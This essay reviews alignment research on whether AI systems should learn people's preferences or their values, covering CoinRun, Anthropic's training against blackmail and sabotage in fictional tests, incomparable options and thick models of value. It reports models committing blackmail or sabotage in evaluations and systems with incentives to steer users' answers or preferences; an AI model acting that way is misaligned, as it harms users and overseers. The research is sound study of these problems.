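Considering both goals raised the success rate by about six points over ordinary training, and one answer from a person added another six. The agent given that answer also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent had passed, which is good evidence that it was pursuing the right goal. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of these misses were due to poor play. Their agent also practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels, which may explain some of its advantage.

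They call the result a solution to the CoinRun problem and hope the algorithm will work more widely. But the algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it in only one game. That game contained nothing as strange as a glowing object on the conveyor belt. The agent was already familiar with coins and right-hand walls, and only had to notice that the coin could be away from the wall.

### Do reasons carry further than examples?

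If Ines says she takes the train to be home for dinner, an analyst can use that reason to predict whether she would take a driverless car. Her choice of the train alone is much less useful. The best evidence that reasons help with unfamiliar cases comes from training chatbots. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional situations where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model initially misbehaved in 22% of runs.

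| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Every example in the second and third rows showed the model resisting temptation, so the large difference between those rows came from how the model explained itself rather than what it did. The advice in the last row was less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Yet it was as effective as 28 times more text about cases like the test, and led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

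Advice does not automatically generalise better. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, compared with 3% from test-like cases with good reasoning. The quality of the reasons evidently mattered more than the type of situation.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the texts didn't deal with the test situations. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why the methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models.

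This bears only indirectly on preference models, because the researchers were teaching a chatbot principles that Anthropic had written, not inferring what one person wanted, and they already knew that blackmail was wrong. However, when they used scores from their RLHF preference model to choose which test-like examples to train on, misbehaviour fell even less than when they simply checked that the chatbot had not misbehaved. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. Its training data, like the rest of the RLHF data at the time, presumably came mostly from ordinary chats.

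In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues come closer to learning one person's preferences. They gave models three demonstrations of how a simulated person did household tasks, then a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a different room. The models either planned immediately or first stated the person's preference in words, such as washing fruit before cutting it. The researchers counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn each plan into the correct one. For GPT-5.5, stating the preference first reduced the average from 14.0 steps to 7.5. Supplying the correct preference reduced it to 5.0.

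Much of the benefit also appeared when a model had to think about the preference without writing it down, so the written words explain only part of the gain. Preferences were also harder to identify when the room changed. For preferences about the order of tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 87% when the demonstrations and the test took place in the same room, and 78% when they took place in different rooms. Xu and colleagues show that a rule in words can help in a new kitchen, where "washing fruit" still means the same thing, but they didn't test cases where the words no longer apply.

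Armstrong gives the example of someone who prefers "natural" products but may have no idea whether a food grown in a new kind of laboratory qualifies. Armstrong would look at what the person associates with the word, such as health, tradition and a lack of pollution. These are easier to apply to the new food, but they may support different answers, and the person may never have had to decide which matters most.

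### Extrapolate, ask or act cautiously

A booking assistant that is unsure about the driverless car can extrapolate from what it knows, ask Ines, or stick to something familiar. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that she cares only about time and money, which would make the car worth 5 to her, and a 20% chance that the car would frighten her, which would make it worth −1. The direct train is worth 3.

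| What the assistant does | What it books | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates | The car | 3.8 |
| Avoids the worst case | The train | 3.0 |
| Asks first | Whichever she prefers | 4.6, minus the cost of asking |

Asking is worth up to 0.8 more than extrapolating, or about €65 at the value of money in Ines's formula. For a single trip, the assistant clearly should ask.

Extrapolating is easy, but her comparisons give no basis for the 80%. If the real chance were 50%, the car would be worth only 2.0 on average, and the assistant should have booked the train, though nothing in its data would have shown this.

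Asking works only if Ines can judge something she has never tried. One question was enough in CoinRun because the algorithm had reduced the problem to two clear pictures. With a less familiar choice, she might make up an answer, and the wording of the question could influence it. Armstrong also warned that a system rewarded according to the answer would have an incentive to steer it. A powerful system would most need to ask when it understands the possible outcomes much better than the person does, which is also when the person's answers are least reliable.

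Ines does 0.8 worse on average here with caution than with extrapolation, because she would probably have liked the car. The prudent CoinRun agent maximised an average, which is different from avoiding the worst case. It could try to reach both the coin and the end of the level, but Ines has to choose between the car and the train, and the car has the higher average. Armstrong's research plan suggests a milder form of caution, in which extreme and ambiguous situations get a small penalty that strong enough reasons could outweigh.

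Any form of caution also requires a safe alternative. Ines can always take the train, but in a flood or an epidemic, even carrying on as usual may lead to outcomes that nobody has judged.

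## Would a complete model of preferences be a model of values?

Suppose a model could predict every choice Ines will ever make. It correctly predicts that she will stay late at the office most evenings and see little of her friends. But as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment*, putting a career ahead of relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A good assistant would protect her working time if she is ambitious, and help her get away from work if she is under pressure.

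A model that also covered hypothetical choices would distinguish someone who wants to stay at work from someone who stays only under pressure, because the second person would go home if the pressure disappeared. The analyst would then know that Ines stays when her boss is watching and leaves when nobody is. But someone would still have to decide which of these choices shows what she values, and predicting more of her choices would not settle that.

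In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broad case against treating preferences as values. They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to meet that standard.
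3. Aligning an AI system with one person means making it satisfy that person's preferences.
4. Aligning it with many people means making it satisfy their combined preferences.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment to see how common such assumptions are. Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximisation, and 79% never defined values. These figures probably overstate the pattern across the field, because the sample came from papers citing four influential works, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from comparisons. The sample also stopped at 2024, before some developers moved towards rubrics and written principles.

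### Preferences made for the occasion

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first thesis because people often have no preference until they construct one from things they care about. This objection does not depend on people making errors when they choose. In their account, a person constructs a preference by evaluating the options by each value separately, working out how to weigh the results against each other, and then deciding.

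For example, a friend asks Ines what she thinks of his novel, which is bad. It would be honest to tell him so, but kind to praise it. She tells him the truth if he is about to pay a printer €5,000, but not if he wrote the novel for his grandmother's birthday. A model with fixed weights for honesty and kindness would get one of these cases wrong. Adding the money at stake as a feature would fix this example, but what Ines tells the next friend might depend on something else.

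The paper also argues that many values aren't observable features the way cost and length are. Someone judging whether research is novel has to compare it with what is already known, and someone judging whether an action is helpful has to work out what the other person is trying to do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept utility functions for small tasks where people readily trade one thing for another, such as travel planning. This objection therefore doesn't apply to the formula for Ines's journeys, as long as it is used only to plan them.

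Fitting a separate reward function for each context doesn't fully solve the problem. If a system maximises its total reward across contexts,

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ),

where sₜ is the situation and cₜ the context at time t, it gains by moving its user into contexts where high rewards are easy to get. A travel assistant might nudge Ines away from visiting her parents and towards beach holidays, which are simpler to book well. The paper's suggested remedy is a system that can't rank one sequence of contexts against another, and so has no reason to prefer either. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

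### Options that cannot be ranked

People may also be unable to rank some options. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) describes a way to test whether two options are exactly equal. If they are, slightly improving one should settle the choice. Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fighting, he would probably be just as torn. No single score can represent this, because any improvement breaks a tie between two equal numbers.

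The usual argument that such gaps are irrational is another money pump. Ines can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona. She has a Lisbon booking with free breakfast, swaps it for Barcelona, then swaps that for Lisbon without breakfast, and ends up with something worse than she started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule works for this sequence of trades, but it makes her choice depend on what she gave up earlier, and a model that scores each booking separately can't represent that dependence.

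Forced choices hide these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that they can even make a fully rational person look irrational. It proposes letting people say that the options are incomparable, and giving the AI system several utilities instead of one. Wang doubts that this would work for large surveys, because people would have to distinguish "I can't rank these" from "I'm not sure" and "they're equally good", which takes careful thought.

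An analyst could instead try to detect the gaps from choices, but wavering makes this difficult. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone is indifferent between two options, an improvement to one that is worth 0.1 to them raises the chance that they choose it from 50% to only 52.5%. Distinguishing that from no change would take well over a thousand answers.

Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a preference as settled only when they all agree. In an invented example with two models, Barcelona scores 5 for cheapness and 8 for architecture, and Lisbon scores 5 for architecture. One model gives cheapness 40% of the weight and the other 60%.

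| Lisbon's score for cheapness | Cheapness counts for 40% | Cheapness counts for 60% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Barcelona, 6.8 to 6.2 | Lisbon, 6.8 to 6.2 | No ranking |
| 8.5 | Barcelona, 6.8 to 6.4 | Lisbon, 7.1 to 6.2 | No ranking |
| 10 | Lisbon, 7.0 to 6.8 | Lisbon, 8.0 to 6.2 | Lisbon |

A discount in Lisbon settles the choice only if it is large. A single model with equal weights would give the cities equal scores in the top row and Lisbon a higher score in the other two.

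Wang has proposed this but hasn't built it. Choosing the range of weights is the difficult part. Reward models also give conflicting results when they are trained on too little data, so a developer would need another way to tell whether Ines can't rank the cities or the analyst hasn't asked her enough questions.

### Preferences that change

If someone's preferences change, an AI system built to satisfy them needs a way to determine which ones to follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were less stable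 for the pairs with the most difficult trade-offs than for the easy ones.

Wavering could account for much of this. To look for real change, the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person tended to agree slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so the study provides little evidence about how people's values change over years.

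Its most useful result is that the people who gave the steadiest answers to the repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices fit both explanations equally well. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

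An AI system can also cause preferences to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that shapes them. A music service could predict Ines's choices perfectly by gradually teaching her to like whatever kind of music it had most of.

### Preferences that a person would disown

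People can have stable, predictable preferences that they would rather not have. Someone may scroll through a social media feed for three hours every night and regret it every morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman who has never had the chance to study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, and a model that predicts her answer perfectly would give an assistant no reason to mention evening classes.

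Combining many people's preferences raises a related problem. In one of the paper's examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. That is evidence about what they would enjoy, but some of them might still think the chatbot wrongs the writers. Even one person can give different answers to "Which would you enjoy?" and "Which is better, all things considered?", and a dataset that records only the chosen option doesn't show which question the person was answering.

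### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps them understand the options without pretending one is best. It respects the values behind their requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account.

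They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, whatever its developers call it. People who compare chatbot responses usually judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they personally like. What counts as an error therefore depends on what is being modeled. If Ines marks a response down because she dislikes exclamation marks, her rating is useful data for a model of her preferences but noise for a model of helpfulness.

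*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes a similar target: what people would want from AI on reflection, such as accuracy instead of flattery.

Wang objects that the standards for a role, like a person's own values, can conflict without anyone being able to rank them. A good assistant should be honest and should also respect a user's wish not to hear bad news, and there is no fixed rule for how much of one to give up for the other. This is a fair objection to the hope that standards will always settle what to do, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly want an assistant that recognises hard choices. A more practical difficulty is that developers would still have to learn the standards from human judgments, often by asking people which of two responses meets them better, so hidden context, misleading features and unfamiliar cases would cause problems there too.

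### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to record why something matters to people, using what they call thick models of value. The name comes from philosophy, where a thin concept such as "better" only ranks things, while a thick one such as "kind" or "healthy" also describes them. A preference order can show that Ines puts her health first, but not that her reason is to be around for her children.

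They don't prescribe particular values. Instead, they suggest four kinds of rule for what can count as one:

- It has to be part of living well, which would exclude getting rich if money is only a means to something else.
- It has to be connected to real life, for instance by justifying an action or, for a social norm, by being one that a community actually accepts.
- It has to pass a basic test of fitness. Honesty, for example, is beneficial from many points of view and in many situations.
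- It has to improve on an earlier value, perhaps by correcting a mistake or explaining what to do when two values conflict.

Ines's answers about the novel illustrate the last rule. Her respect for her friend explains why she is honest when he is about to waste his money and tactful when he has written the novel as a present.

The paper's main worked example is moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, one of its authors, developed with colleagues. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to users such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with an instruction such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When they reflected on what they would pay attention to in such a conversation, they mentioned, for example, whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value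 to another in that situation would become wiser, and the researchers built a graph from these judgments.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging for a topic as divisive as abortion, but it doesn't show that the graph recorded what people valued. The interviewer may have led them to more agreeable answers, and Edelman and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate what users would have said from what a model suggested. The judgments about wisdom are also pairwise comparisons, though of values instead of outcomes. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

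Written principles, such as an AI company's constitution, do not satisfy them either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. This criticism applies most strongly to short slogans, since the reasons explained in Anthropic's training texts helped without any formal structure.

### What can defenders of preferences say?

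Many of these objections apply only to someone who defines a person's values as whatever they choose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell defends preferences as the objective without defining them that way. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. Ines's three hours of scrolling would be evidence, which the machine could weigh against her regret in the morning. Because such a machine might be wrong about what people want, it has an incentive to let them switch it off.

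Russell's position is closer to the critics' than it looks. Like him, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the preferences researchers collect are information about what people care about. They disagree with him about whether AI systems should learn a more accurate set of preferences or the values and norms that produce them. Russell leaves open how to choose for someone whose preferences change and what to do about evil preferences. The critics consider both problems fundamental.

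One way to improve the target is to use the preferences someone would have if they knew more and thought longer. This excludes many preferences that people would disown, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution. They argue that it fails when preferences change for reasons other than learning new facts. If Ines practises the cello until she loves music that used to bore her, neither taste is based on better knowledge of the facts.

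*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests relying on axioms of rational preference that most people accept, because an AI system that copied people's actual choices would also copy their oversights. Avoiding circular preferences is a good candidate for such an axiom. But these axioms only require a person's preferences to be consistent with each other, so a cruel person could satisfy them.

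Edelman and colleagues' deeper objection is that idealising preferences brings in outside judgments, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information or which choices to exclude because of addiction. They are right, but thick models also need outside judgments and differ mainly in stating their theory of value openly. The paper argues that even ordinary surveys depend on such a theory, since researchers must choose from infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher must already know that choices between truth and kindness are relevant.

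Defenders can accommodate incomplete preferences by dropping the requirement that every pair has a ranking and keeping the other requirements, as Wang does with several reward models. This means giving up a single score, but it is a much smaller change than giving up preferences.

The best argument for preferences is practical. Wang notes that data on people's choices are abundant, and that the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. A model of choices can also be tested on choices held out from training, but there is no list of Ines's true values to check a thick model against. These are good reasons to keep collecting comparisons whatever the target is, but they don't show that preferences are the right target.

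### Does a readable model give reasons?

An interpretable preference model seems to offer what the critics want, because people can see what its predictions depend on. Some of the dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues name, such as moral integrity, are also much closer to values than to measurements, and a language model has to understand the whole situation to judge them.

But a weight on a named feature still shows only how the feature relates to choices. Movva and colleagues found that people reject responses emphasising sustainability. The likely reason was irrelevance, but a readable model could capture the pattern accurately without showing that. Similarly, the price that Ines's formula puts on an hour doesn't show whether she wants to be home for dinner or hates sitting still.

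A model that connected travel time to dinner, as de Font-Reaulx's proposal would, comes closer to recording a reason. An analyst could test it with ordinary comparisons by checking whether Ines still minds a slow train when her parents eat late. Comparisons can check this part of a thick model because a reason implies when a preference should disappear, but they can't show whether Ines would stand by that reason.

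Ines could judge that herself if the model were readable. She might find that she avoids holiday flats whose owners have foreign names, feel ashamed, and ask for that rule to be removed. The model would then predict her past choices less well, though it might describe her values better. Her approval alone wouldn't show that the description had improved, because people in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film study preferred summaries that included their own edits even when those edits didn't improve the predictions.
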